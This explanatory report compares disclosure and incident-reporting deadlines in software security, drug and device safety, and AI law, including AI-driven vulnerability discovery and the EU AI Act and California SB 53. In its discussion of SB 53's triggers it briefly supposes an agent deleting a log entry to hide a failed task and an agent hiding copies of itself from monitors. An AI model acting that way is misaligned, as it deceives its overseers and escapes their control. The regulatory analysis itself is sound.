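The first notice is short because a company knows little on the first day. Severe security incidents follow the same first two steps, but the final report is due a month after the second notice. An incident can count as severe if it is "capable of" damaging a product's ability to protect important data, so this duty, unlike the AI Act's, does not require actual harm. Reporting near misses is voluntary.

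None of these deadlines requires the manufacturer to have a fix by a certain date. For an exploited flaw, the time limit for the final report starts only once a corrective measure exists, although the authorities can request interim reports. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, but the Act doesn't specify a number of hours. If the manufacturer takes too long, the authorities may inform users directly.

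### Known attacks count for more than severity

| Source of the deadline | Required action | No known attack | Known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Publish the flaw | 45 days | Possibly sooner |
| Google Project Zero | Release a patch before publication | 90 days | 7 days |
| CISA | Repair the affected system | From 3 days to the next major upgrade | 3 or 14 days |
| European Union | Warn the authorities | No duty to report a flaw | 24 hours |

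Evidence of an attack shortens, or can shorten, the time allowed under all four schemes. Project Zero allows 90 days for both moderate and critical flaws, but cuts that by more than 90% if an attack is under way.

CISA's table allows a direct comparison of the two influences. Changing one answer while holding the other three constant gives eight comparisons for each question.

| Change | Comparisons in which the deadline gets shorter |
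|---|---|
| The flaw enters the catalogue | 7 of 8 |
| Outsiders can reach the system | 6 of 8 |
| Attackers can automate the attack | 6 of 8 |
| Attackers gain total instead of partial control | 4 of 8 |

Entry in the catalogue shortens the deadline in every case but one, where the deadline is already three days and the agency must add a check for intruders. These counts don't show the rule's daily effect, since some combinations are much more common than others. Still, a flaw that gives total control of an internal computer can wait for the next upgrade if nobody has exploited it and the attack is hard to automate. A flaw that gives only partial control of the same computer has a 14-day deadline if attackers have used it anywhere.

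This order makes sense for two reasons. In the previous section's containment rule, *p* is the chance that the danger is real, and a confirmed attack raises it nearly to one, while a high theoretical score leaves it unchanged. An attack also removes most of the benefit of secrecy, because at least some attackers already know about the flaw.

The catalogue contains only attacks that someone has noticed, which is a weakness. CISA's new questions also leave out whether harm can be reversed. The question about public exposure has replaced the older tree's question about mission and public well-being, which considered irreversible harm. Two flaws with the same answers to all four questions now get the same deadline, even if one would expose patients' records and the other a canteen's menus. The deadlines are maximums, so an agency may repair the first flaw sooner, but the directive's table gives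 it no reason to.

### Do the deadlines make anyone faster?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) provides the best-known statistical evidence. It combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public source of information about flaws, to compare how quickly vendors released patches before and after public disclosure. Disclosure raised the chance of a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Vendors also responded faster to more severe flaws. The data come from the early 2000s, and the flaws disclosed early may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The study also measured only the effect of disclosure, so the effect of a threat to disclose has to be inferred.

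Project Zero's record is more direct evidence about the threat. Google Project Zero (2019) reports that one vendor became 40% faster over seven years at responding to flaws in the same product, and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Security Magazine's *Google Announces Project Zero's Full 90 Day Disclosure Policy* reports that by early 2020 vendors were fixing 97.7% of the flaws the team reported to them within the 90-day deadline. The team's 2022 review of its own data found that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier.

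These figures have no comparison group, and vendors may have improved for other reasons. Project Zero also deals mostly with large companies with their own security teams. Its policy stands out because vendors can believe its threat to publish. The team extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, including Spectre and Meltdown, a pair of flaws in computer processors that took 216 days.

A patch protects nobody until users install it, and the results for installation are worse. Organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which Tenable cites. The median time to a full repair was 43 days, about three times the old directive's standard 14. Most organisations didn't have to meet that deadline, so the figures don't measure the directive's effect on agencies. Even agencies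 faced no penalty for missing the deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

The new tiers are partly a response to this shortage of effort. When CISA applied them to one large agency's flaws, about 1% needed repair within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. A tier system can save as much time on the least urgent flaws as it adds on the most urgent ones, though one agency is weak evidence for a general estimate.

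Attackers are often faster than the people installing patches. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, studied 138 flaws disclosed in 2023 that attackers had exploited. Attackers exploited 97 of these before a patch existed. Of the other 41, they exploited 12% within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. The sample leaves out the many flaws that nobody exploits, and it predates the AI tools of 2026. Still, it suggests that withholding a flaw's details for 30 days after a patch offers limited protection, because attackers can work out what the vendor fixed by comparing the old code with the new.

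### AI-driven discovery and the shrinking window

Disclosure windows developed when finding a serious flaw took skill and time. AI models now find them in bulk. Anthropic's public dashboard gives these totals for its Claude models' searches of open-source software, as of 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
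| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to have a patch | 629 |

The reports went to 680 projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Only 12% of the reported flaws had a known patch. That isn't a final success rate, because many reports were recent. Some may also be false alarms, since 3,225 had gone straight to maintainers without an outside check. But checking and repairing flaws are now the slow steps.

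The dashboard also shows that a deadline that starts with a report doesn't cover flaws still waiting to be reported. Of the 6,009 flaws that outside firms confirmed, Anthropic had passed only 1,862 to maintainers. Some of the remaining 4,147 may be duplicates of earlier reports, but Anthropic says it is holding back many confirmed flaws for lack of capacity. Someone else could find those flaws while no disclosure window is running.

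Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced on 16 November that the standard 90-day window would fall to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for all others. Anthropic shortened its windows because, as Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, AI has made it more likely that several people will find the same flaw. The 90-day window was based on the assumption that a flaw could stay private for months.

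Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that somebody else finds a given flaw within 90 days. If AI makes such discoveries ten times as frequent, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Shortening the window to 30 days reduces it to about 30%, still three times the original risk. Getting back to 10% would take a nine-day window. Not every second finder is an attacker, and AI can also help to write patches. But if rediscovery has really become that common, a 30-day window is a compromise with what maintainers can manage and doesn't restore the old level of safety.

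Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets the following terms for flaws reported from 1 January 2027. A high severity rating shortens the ordinary window by 15 days, and an attack shortens either window to seven days. If Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about severity, Anthropic will generally accept the maintainer's view unless there is credible evidence of exploitation. Maintainers who are making progress can have another 14 days, or another seven if an attack is under way. After a patch, Anthropic will usually wait 30 days before publishing full technical details.

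Anthropic also promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project's maintainers before sending them large numbers of reports. This keeps them from being overloaded, but it lengthens the time during which Anthropic knows about a flaw and they don't. Flaws under active attack are exempt from the pacing.

A deadline also loses force if the finder doesn't act on it. In June 2026 the security company VulnCheck counted ten Anthropic findings that had passed the 90-day limit without publication, with another 168 due to reach it within 30 days. According to IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's November announcement, maintainers of high and critical flaws already past the limit get 30 more days, and on 1 January 2027 Anthropic will start publishing any that remain unrepaired.

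OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) does not commit to "strict publication timelines" for flaws that its people and AI systems find in other companies' software. OpenAI normally waits for the vendor's consent, but it may publish if there is credible evidence of an attack, or if the vendor can't be reached or hasn't acted diligently. This puts less pressure on a small project with hundreds of reports to read. But the policy lacks the fixed date that makes Project Zero's threat to publish credible, and a vendor can't know in advance how much delay OpenAI will tolerate.

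Google has tried adding an earlier, more limited disclosure. In a trial that Willis (2025) announced, its Project Zero team names the vendor, the product and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw, but withholds the technical details. Companies that build on the affected software then know that a fix may be coming. The trial also includes Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding flaws.

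### What carries over to AI systems

A disclosure window is of little use if someone who finds a flaw has nowhere to report it, and many AI companies have no way to receive a private report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no disclosure policy. Only 18% mentioned risks specific to AI.

Where a channel exists, software security's practice of prioritizing known attacks carries over well to AI. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can often check its logs for people exploiting a flaw, whereas a traditional software vendor usually can't see what happens on its customers' machines. But logs show only what passes through the model, so the immediate triggers in the previous section are still needed.

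The length of the window is harder to transfer because it depends on two features of ordinary software. One is that a flaw has a definite fix. Engineers can change the faulty line of code in the email server, run the attack again and see it fail. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose has no faulty line to change. Its developer can retrain it or add a filter, and the bad answer may become rarer, but a differently worded question may still produce it. Retraining can also change answers that were correct.

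Project Zero's 30-day period and the Cyber Resilience Act's 14-day period both start when a patch or other measure becomes available. If an AI developer reduces dangerous answers from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, someone has to decide whether that counts as a fix. The developer and the finder would need to agree on a target rate and a test before the window opened, or they could argue about the end date indefinitely.

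Software disclosure windows also allow time for users to install the patch. The developer of a hosted model can change it for everyone at once, so users don't need 30 days of secrecy to update. The developer can also limit the harm from a flaw within hours by switching off a feature, long before a lasting repair is ready. For hosted AI, it makes sense to split the single window into a short deadline for containment and a longer one for reducing the failure rate.

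US rules for cloud services, which are also under central control, offer a precedent. Under FedRAMP, a full repair may not be necessary once a provider has reduced a flaw's danger enough that attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the system over the internet. CISA's deadlines also lengthen if an agency takes the affected system off the public internet. An AI developer could use the same method to move a flaw into a slower tier, provided someone tests whether the temporary measure works.

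Central control also removes one of the usual reasons for telling the public about a flaw, because users of a hosted model have no fix to install. OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes, including those that users must act to resolve, but generally not to problems on its own servers. But someone who followed a hosted model's advice before the fix may still need a warning, and another developer's model may have the same weakness.

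Models that people download and run themselves are closer to ordinary software, but their release is harder to reverse. The developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch, and a person who wants the dangerous behaviour has a reason to keep the old one. Allowing thirty days to install a fix doesn't reduce the risk from that person's copy.

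## What does safety reporting for drugs and medical devices show?

Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects, relies on reports of suspected harm because it is often hard to prove that a drug was the cause. A doctor whose patient develops liver failure a month after starting a new drug often can't tell whether the drug was to blame. Companies must report suspected harms to a regulator by a fixed deadline, long before anyone can prove the cause, and analysts later search the accumulated reports for patterns. Many AI incidents resemble the liver failure more than a software flaw, which an engineer can usually reproduce on demand. This is especially true when a chatbot's advice was one of several influences on a person.

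### Three questions that set the deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) use definitions they agreed on with other regulators through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). FDA's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995) covers drugs in clinical trials, and EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) covers drugs on the market. Under both, a company has to answer three questions about a reported reaction.

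The first question is whether the reaction was serious. A reaction is serious if it kills the patient, puts the patient's life at risk, leads to a hospital stay or a lasting disability, or causes a birth defect. An event that needed treatment to prevent one of these outcomes usually counts too. "Severe" describes intensity, so a severe headache is normally not serious. Permanent harm is enough to make a reaction serious even if nobody's life was in danger, whereas the five-level AI harm scale considers permanence only near the top.

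The company then checks whether the reaction was expected, meaning that the product's label already describes it. A known reaction counts as unexpected if it is worse or more specific than the label indicates. If it kills someone, it is unexpected unless the label warns that it can be fatal. When a company with a marketed drug is unsure, it must treat the reaction as unexpected.

Finally, there must be a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the reaction. In a trial, either the doctor or the sponsor (the company running the trial) can make that judgement. For a marketed drug, an unprompted report from a doctor or patient counts as a suspicion, so the company can't withhold it just because the cause is unproven.

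| Where the drug is | Type of reaction | Maximum time to report |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial | Unexpected and fatal or life-threatening | 7 days, then a fuller report within 8 more |
| Clinical trial | Unexpected and otherwise serious | 15 days |
| On the US market | Serious and unexpected | 15 days |
| On the EU market | Serious, whether or not expected | 15 days |
| On the EU market | Not serious | 90 days |

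EMA's *Compliance notifications explanation and Q&A* (2025) gives the legal basis for the EU's limits. The 90-day limit for non-serious cases is unusual. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* compares five regulators and finds that the other four collect these cases only in periodic summaries.

Sponsors must report a death in a drug trial within seven days, but in the US and EU, companies have the ordinary 15 days once the drug is on the market. The FDA requires the faster trial report because it may lead the agency to suspend or restrict the trial. The deadline therefore depends on both how bad the harm is and what the recipient might need to decide. China gives more weight to the death itself, requiring a preliminary notice within 24 hours for marketed drugs, followed by a complete report within 15 days.

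### Day zero and the minimum report

A valid report needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect drug and a suspected reaction. "Identifiable" means only that there is evidence of a real person. The patient's age or sex is enough, and the reporter can remain anonymous. A claim that "twenty patients" fell ill doesn't qualify until the company can connect the reaction to a specific patient. A social-media username doesn't qualify on its own either.

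Day zero is the date when anyone working for the company, including a contractor, has enough information to recognise a valid report. Suppose a nurse phones a contractor's helpline on 1 June and says that a woman in her sixties developed liver failure while taking the drug. The company must report by 16 June, even if nobody at its headquarters hears about the call until 10 June. If the hospital adds on 12 June that the woman has died, the company has until 27 June to send a follow-up report, but the first report is still due on 16 June. If a case seemed minor at first, the 15 days start on the date when new information shows that it was serious.

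This rule would settle one of the ambiguities in the earlier example of a hospital whose warning about a chatbot went unread for a week. For a drug company, the clock would start when the message arrived, so a disorganised inbox would not extend its deadline. The low minimum matters just as much, because a company that could wait for medical records or a diagnosis before the clock started could delay almost any difficult case.

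### The EU device ladder and the AI Act

Article 87 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, reprinted in Medical Device HQ's *MDR Article 87*, sets three time limits for reporting incidents with medical devices, with shorter limits for more severe incidents. Article 73 of the AI Act uses the same three limits but applies them to somewhat different events.

| Limit | Medical devices | High-risk AI systems |
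|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious public health threat | Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 10 days | Death, or unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health | Death |
| 15 days | Other serious incidents | Other serious incidents |

The time limits in Article 87, like those in Article 73, are maximums, and both articles allow an incomplete first report. The European Commission says in its draft guidance on Article 73 that device guidance inspired its list of serious harms to health. This concerns the definition of harm, so it doesn't show that legislators copied the deadlines.

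Two people with the same injury could have their cases reported on different deadlines. If a faulty insulin pump unexpectedly leaves a patient with brain damage, the manufacturer has 10 days to report it. If an AI system that ranks emergency calls sent an ambulance too late and left a caller with the same injury, the AI Act would allow 15 days. An AI system that is itself a medical device stays under the device rules for injuries, and Article 73 of the AI Act adds only a duty to report infringements of fundamental rights.

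The top reporting tier for medical devices also covers possible future harm. HALMED, Croatia's regulator, explains in *Medical Devices* that a serious public health threat includes the possibility of several deaths at short intervals, so a manufacturer may have to report within two days even if no one has died yet. For infrastructure, the AI Act's two-day tier applies only to a disruption that is already serious and irreversible.

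Article 87 also requires a device manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable to report it anyway, within the usual time limit, which Article 73 does not. The rule keeps manufacturers from using up the time on a long internal debate about definitions, but it also adds reports that turn out not to matter.

The device limits may soon diverge from the AI Act's. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 15-day limit for devices to 30 days, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). The law firm Gleiss Lutz says the extension would not cover public health threats, deaths or serious deterioration in health. If the proposal became law, the deadline for reporting the least urgent serious incidents would be twice as long for devices as for AI.

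### Harms that no single case reveals

Suppose 10,000 older patients take a drug for a year, and 100 of them would have had a heart attack anyway. If the drug causes 30 more, doctors see 130 heart attacks. Because heart attacks are not unusual at that age, no individual doctor has much reason to suspect the drug, and nobody could tell which 30 patients it harmed. Even a one-hour reporting deadline would not reveal the problem, because it is visible only in the totals.

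Medicine therefore has a second, slower reporting channel. Drug companies send regulators periodic reports on all reactions to a product, including many that never needed an individual report. Under the FDA's trial guideline, a clinically important rise in the rate of a known serious reaction may also warrant rapid notice, even though each case alone would be expected. Device manufacturers in the EU must also report statistically significant increases in non-serious incidents or known side effects if these could upset the balance between a device's benefits and risks. Manufacturers decide in advance what counts as a significant increase and state it in their monitoring plans. Chatbot developers could set up the rate alarm described earlier for cumulative harms in much the same way.

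Regulators can also compare products. In a disproportionality analysis, they check whether a reaction makes up a larger share of the reports on one drug than of the reports on all others. Here is an example with invented figures:

| | Liver injury | Other reactions | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Liver injury accounts for 20 of the 500 reports on drug A (4%) and 1,000 of the 100,000 reports on other drugs (1%). Dividing the first share by the second gives a proportional reporting ratio of 4. If drug A had the same share as the other drugs, about 5 of its reports would involve liver injury instead of 20.

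To see whether chance could explain the difference, an analyst calculates the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm:

√(1/20 − 1/500 + 1/1,000 − 1/100,000) ≈ 0.22

This gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.6 to 6.2. Since the whole interval is well above 1, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The ratio of 4 is a signal, meaning a reason to read the cases closely and run a proper study. It doesn't show that drug A quadruples the risk of liver injury, because the calculation doesn't include how many people took the drug. The ratio would be 4 whether ten thousand people took it or ten million.

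Because the method doesn't use the number of users, it can tolerate missing reports. If doctors report only a tenth of all reactions, evenly across drugs and types of reaction, every number in the table shrinks by the same factor and the ratio stays at 4. Uneven reporting distorts the ratio. If news coverage doubles the reports of liver injury on drug A from 20 to 40, the ratio rises to 7.7 although no more patients have fallen ill. An additional 500 reports of nausea on drug A would instead lower the ratio from 4 to 2, because liver injury would make up a smaller share of the drug's reports.

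The FDA receives about 6 million reports a year, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*. In March 2026 the agency began combining its databases into one that publishes reports in real time. CIDRAP says it is unclear whether or how the agency will verify them. Faster publication may help outside researchers find signals sooner, but it could also add to the kind of publicity that distorts the ratio.

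### How well the system performs

Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic published the best-known study of late drug reports in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2015. They examined 1.6 million reports of serious, unexpected reactions that manufacturers had sent to the FDA since 2004. Their main result was that 9.94% missed the 15-day limit, according to MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events*. Andrews (2015) writes in *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* that almost 40,000 reports took more than six months.

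A larger study in *The BMJ* covers 4.4 million medical device reports, which US manufacturers have 30 days to submit. The figures below come from BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* and the two accounts of the drug study.

| | Drugs, 2004 to mid-2014 | Devices, September 2019 to December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 15 days | 30 days |
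| Reports known to be late | 10% | 14% |
| Reports of deaths known to be late | 12% | 7% |

Manufacturers filed about 600,000 device reports demonstrably late. Another 685,000 had missing or invalid dates, so nobody can tell whether they were on time. BMJ Group's opening claim that manufacturers missed the deadline for more than 1.2 million reports is therefore too strong. The missing and invalid dates are still a serious defect, since a regulator can't enforce a deadline without knowing when it started.

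Drug companies were slower to report deaths than other reactions, even after Ma and his colleagues allowed for patients' age, sex and other medicines. The researchers acknowledge that companies may have spent the extra time verifying the deaths, but the rules require companies to forward a report without verifying it first. Device manufacturers, by contrast, were late less often with deaths than with injuries or malfunctions. Three of these manufacturers were responsible for more than half of the late reports, so a regulator could prevent many late reports by pursuing a few companies, without shortening the deadline for everyone.

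Penalties for late reporting alone have been weak. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events* reports that in 2015 the editor of *JAMA Internal Medicine* noted that no company had faced disciplinary action for missing the FDA's deadline. Concealment has led to larger penalties. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* records that three manufacturers paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines, partly for failing to inform the FDA and doctors about serious reactions to four drugs. Companies can also make late reports appear on time, because they supply the date of receipt and the seriousness rating themselves. The FDA has accused some companies of altering the dates or downgrading the ratings.

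The EMA has taken a milder approach. Since September 2025 it has sent companies a monthly list of their late reports, beginning with the 20 companies that submit the most reports. Its system calculates lateness automatically. A serious report filed on day 14 counts as late if the database rejects it for an error and the company resubmits it on day 16.

Most of the delay in reporting drug reactions comes before a company's 15-day reporting period starts. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* measured the time from the start of a reaction to the report's arrival at the FDA. For three drugs with previously unknown reactions, the median was between 173 and 328 days. A company that used all 15 days would account for less than a tenth of that time.

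The same study found a large change after the FDA issued public warnings about these reactions:

| Drug | Median before the warning | Median after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Telithromycin | 328 days | 16 days |
| Varenicline | 173 days | 57 days |
| Exenatide | 238 days | 87 days |

Part of the fall may be an artefact, because a reaction that began shortly before the data ended could only appear if someone reported it quickly. Still, a public warning can speed up detection, because doctors and patients are more likely to recognise a reaction once they have heard of it.

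Many reactions never reach a regulator, and their number is hard to establish because nobody records them. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* warns that, for this reason, the FDA's device reports can't show how common any type of event is. The number of reports could double just because people are paying more attention, without any increase in harm.

At the same time, the FDA gets too many reports that aren't useful. *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016) describes how agency officials examined a random sample of 160 expedited trial reports from 2015. Only 38 concerned reactions that were serious, unexpected and possibly caused by the drug. Of these, 16 described events that doctors would anticipate in such patients anyway, such as complications of the disease. That left 22 useful reports, or 14% of the sample. The agency's cancer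 office alone was receiving more than 17,000 expedited reports a year.

The FDA changed its rules in 2010 to eliminate uninformative reports of single cases, but the number sent to the cancer office rose slightly. The officials blamed fear of liability, differences between countries' rules and unclear thresholds for reporting combined data. A company risks little by sending a useless report but may end up in court for withholding an important one. *Reducing Uninformative IND Safety Reports* (Bonomi, Stuccio and colleagues, 2020) proposes drawing up a list in advance, for lung cancer trials, of the serious events that patients are likely to suffer with or without the drug. According to RQA's *Sponsor responsibilities* (2025), the FDA was still issuing guidance to reduce over-reporting fifteen years after the rule change.

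### How far the analogy holds

A drug's composition stays the same for years, so analysts can pool 20 liver injuries from two years of reports. If a developer updates its chatbot every two months, 20 incidents over two years are spread across 12 versions, an average of fewer than two per version. The developer should therefore record the exact version and settings with every incident. In drug trials, companies cross-reference a reaction to one form of a drug, such as a tablet, to its other forms. The developer could do the same with successive model versions, so that earlier incidents still count after an update, though it would sometimes blame a new version for a fault it had already repaired.

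The distinction between expected and unexpected harm is harder to apply to AI because AI products have no regulator-approved label. If developers wrote their own lists of known failures, they could move almost any failure into a slower reporting class by listing it. EU device law limits this tactic by exempting a side effect from individual reporting only if the manufacturer has clearly documented it, quantified it and included it in trend reporting. A developer that wanted slower deadlines for known chatbot errors could reasonably face the same conditions.

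Measuring exposure, or how much a product is used, differs less between AI and medical products than it first appears. The developer of a hosted model can count conversations, which is more than a drug company can usually learn about how patients take its tablets. Outsiders don't have those counts, but they often lack usage counts for medical devices too. *Safety of EndoAnchors in real-world use*, a study of a surgical implant, had to rely on the manufacturer for the number of systems surgeons had used, a round figure of 7,000. For AI, the harder problem is choosing a unit, since one weekly user may exchange three messages and another three thousand. There is no usage count for models that people download and run themselves.

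Disproportionality analysis needs no exposure count, but it needs a large pool of reports from competing products, described in the same terms, which AI does not have. A single developer could still compare versions or features of its own product if it classified complaints consistently.

Medicine has no agreed test of causality either. The FDA's 1995 guideline lists terms such as "probably", "possibly" and "likely related" and notes that no international standard exists for them. But medicine has a low threshold for reporting, which lets companies act before they have settled the question of causality. AI developers could adopt that threshold now. They also have an advantage, because they can often read the conversation and run it again to see whether the model repeats its advice. But they can't tell from a log whether the advice changed what the person did, which is the hard part of a case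 involving suicide or violence.

The drug rules are also written for injuries to people who took the drug. AI can harm people who never used the system, such as a woman whose classmate uses an image generator to make a sexual picture of her, and a propaganda campaign may have no identifiable victim. An AI version of the four minimum criteria would have to replace "patient" with an affected person or group, and should also cover dangerous behaviour that has not hurt anyone yet. Drug companies report medication errors that never reached a patient only where local rules require it, and the guideline does not require an identifiable patient for these reports.

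## What deadlines does the law set for AI incidents?

AI incident laws set deadlines of 24 hours to 15 days, but most apply only after harm has happened. Some of the most dangerous events, such as the theft of a powerful model, may not trigger any deadline. Drug companies face deadlines of similar length, but they must report a suspected reaction before anyone has shown that the drug caused it.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
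|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In effect** | From December 2027 | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| **Who reports** | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, if they signed | Developers of frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| **To whom** | National authority, or in some cases the EU's AI Office | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a body such as the police | State of New York |
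| **Trigger** | Serious incident | Serious incident, including some security breaches | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, as in California |
| **Clock starts** | Provider or deployer becomes aware | Developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | Developer discovers the incident | Developer determines that an incident occurred |
| **Deadline** | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
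| **Follow-up** | Complete report if the first was incomplete | Updates every four weeks, then a final report | Amended report, optional | |
| **Highest penalty** | Set by each member state | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the underlying duty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

All these deadlines are for notifying an authority. Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate and take corrective action "without delay", but it sets no number of days for either.

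### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

Mengesha and colleagues distinguish two reporting duties in the AI Act. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful models behind products such as ChatGPT.

The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems have not taken effect. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, including recruitment and credit scoring. The later one applies to AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as lifts. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so in practice its first compulsory reports are about a year away.

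Once the rules apply, providers will have 2, 10 or 15 days to report an incident, as set out in the comparison with medical devices. The two-day deadline covers serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure and a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of laws protecting individuals that affects people in several member states. The Act's definition includes breaches that are *likely* to harm them, so this is one of the few cases where the fastest deadline can apply before harm occurs.

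The provider must report a death as soon as it suspects that the system was a cause, and no later than 10 days after learning of the death. The national authority then has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. So if the provider takes the full 10 days, the authority might not act until 17 days after the provider learned of the death.

In these tiers, reversibility appears only in the infrastructure category, where it limits what the provider has to report. Suppose an AI system that balances a power grid causes a six-hour blackout, and engineers then fully restore the supply. The disruption was serious but arguably not irreversible, so the provider would have to report it only if it also caused another listed harm, such as a serious injury. The containment rule described earlier would justify a longer deadline for a reversible blackout than for an irreversible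 one, but this category sets no deadline for reversible blackouts. The provider also has five times as long to report a death as to report permanent damage to a grid, even though a death is irreversible.

Under Article 26, a deployer, such as a hospital, that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, for example because the company has closed or doesn't answer, the reporting rules of Article 73 apply to the deployer instead.

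The European Commission reads "immediately" as 24 hours in draft guidance that it published for consultation in September 2025, but the AI Act itself doesn't specify that number. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, so even the draft was late. A hospital can sensibly plan around 24 hours, but that number isn't settled law.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

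Article 55 already requires developers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets deadlines for these reports. Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it and Meta refused, but Article 55 binds all four.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
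| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The Code uses staged reporting: the developer files a short first notice, then fuller reports as facts emerge. While an incident is unresolved, the developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Article 73 also allows an incomplete first report but sets no deadline for the complete one, so a provider could leave an authority with only the incomplete report for months.

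The five-day tier is the Code's most useful addition. A developer whose model weights have been stolen must report the theft without waiting to learn what the thieves do with them. The Code sets a shorter deadline for a security breach than for a death. This is reasonable because a quick report of a theft may help the authorities prevent later harm, whereas a death has already happened by the time anyone reports it.

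The general-purpose rules also carry larger penalties than California's. A company with €500 million in turnover can be fined up to €15 million for breaching Article 55, and one with €20 billion up to €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation for either company.

### California's four triggers

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. The law defines four kinds:

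| Event | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm resulting from it |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | None, but other conditions apply |

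The injury requirement came partly from late amendments. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they limited some kinds of incident to cases of actual harm and cut the highest penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The second trigger, "harm resulting from" a catastrophic risk, is ambiguous. The thresholds mentioned earlier for such a risk are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The natural reading is that a developer reports only when harm on that scale occurs. But the trigger doesn't repeat the numbers, so someone could argue that a smaller disaster of the same kind also counts. A developer with 15 days to decide would probably prefer the narrower reading.

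The fourth trigger requires the model to deceive its own developer, not only users, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. The deception must also show a "materially increased catastrophic risk". An agent that deletes a log entry to hide a failed task has deceived its developer, but the company could reasonably argue that this doesn't make a catastrophe more likely. An agent that hides copies of itself from the people monitoring it would be a much stronger case.

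SB 53's 24-hour deadline applies only when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as such an incident only once it has injured someone, so the deadline can help prevent only later injuries. If thieves stole a model's weights and announced an attack for the next morning, the 24 hours would not start. A developer would presumably call the police anyway, but SB 53's incident clause wouldn't require it.

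California's law sets a deadline for every frontier developer to report incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue face a civil penalty under the law for missing it. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

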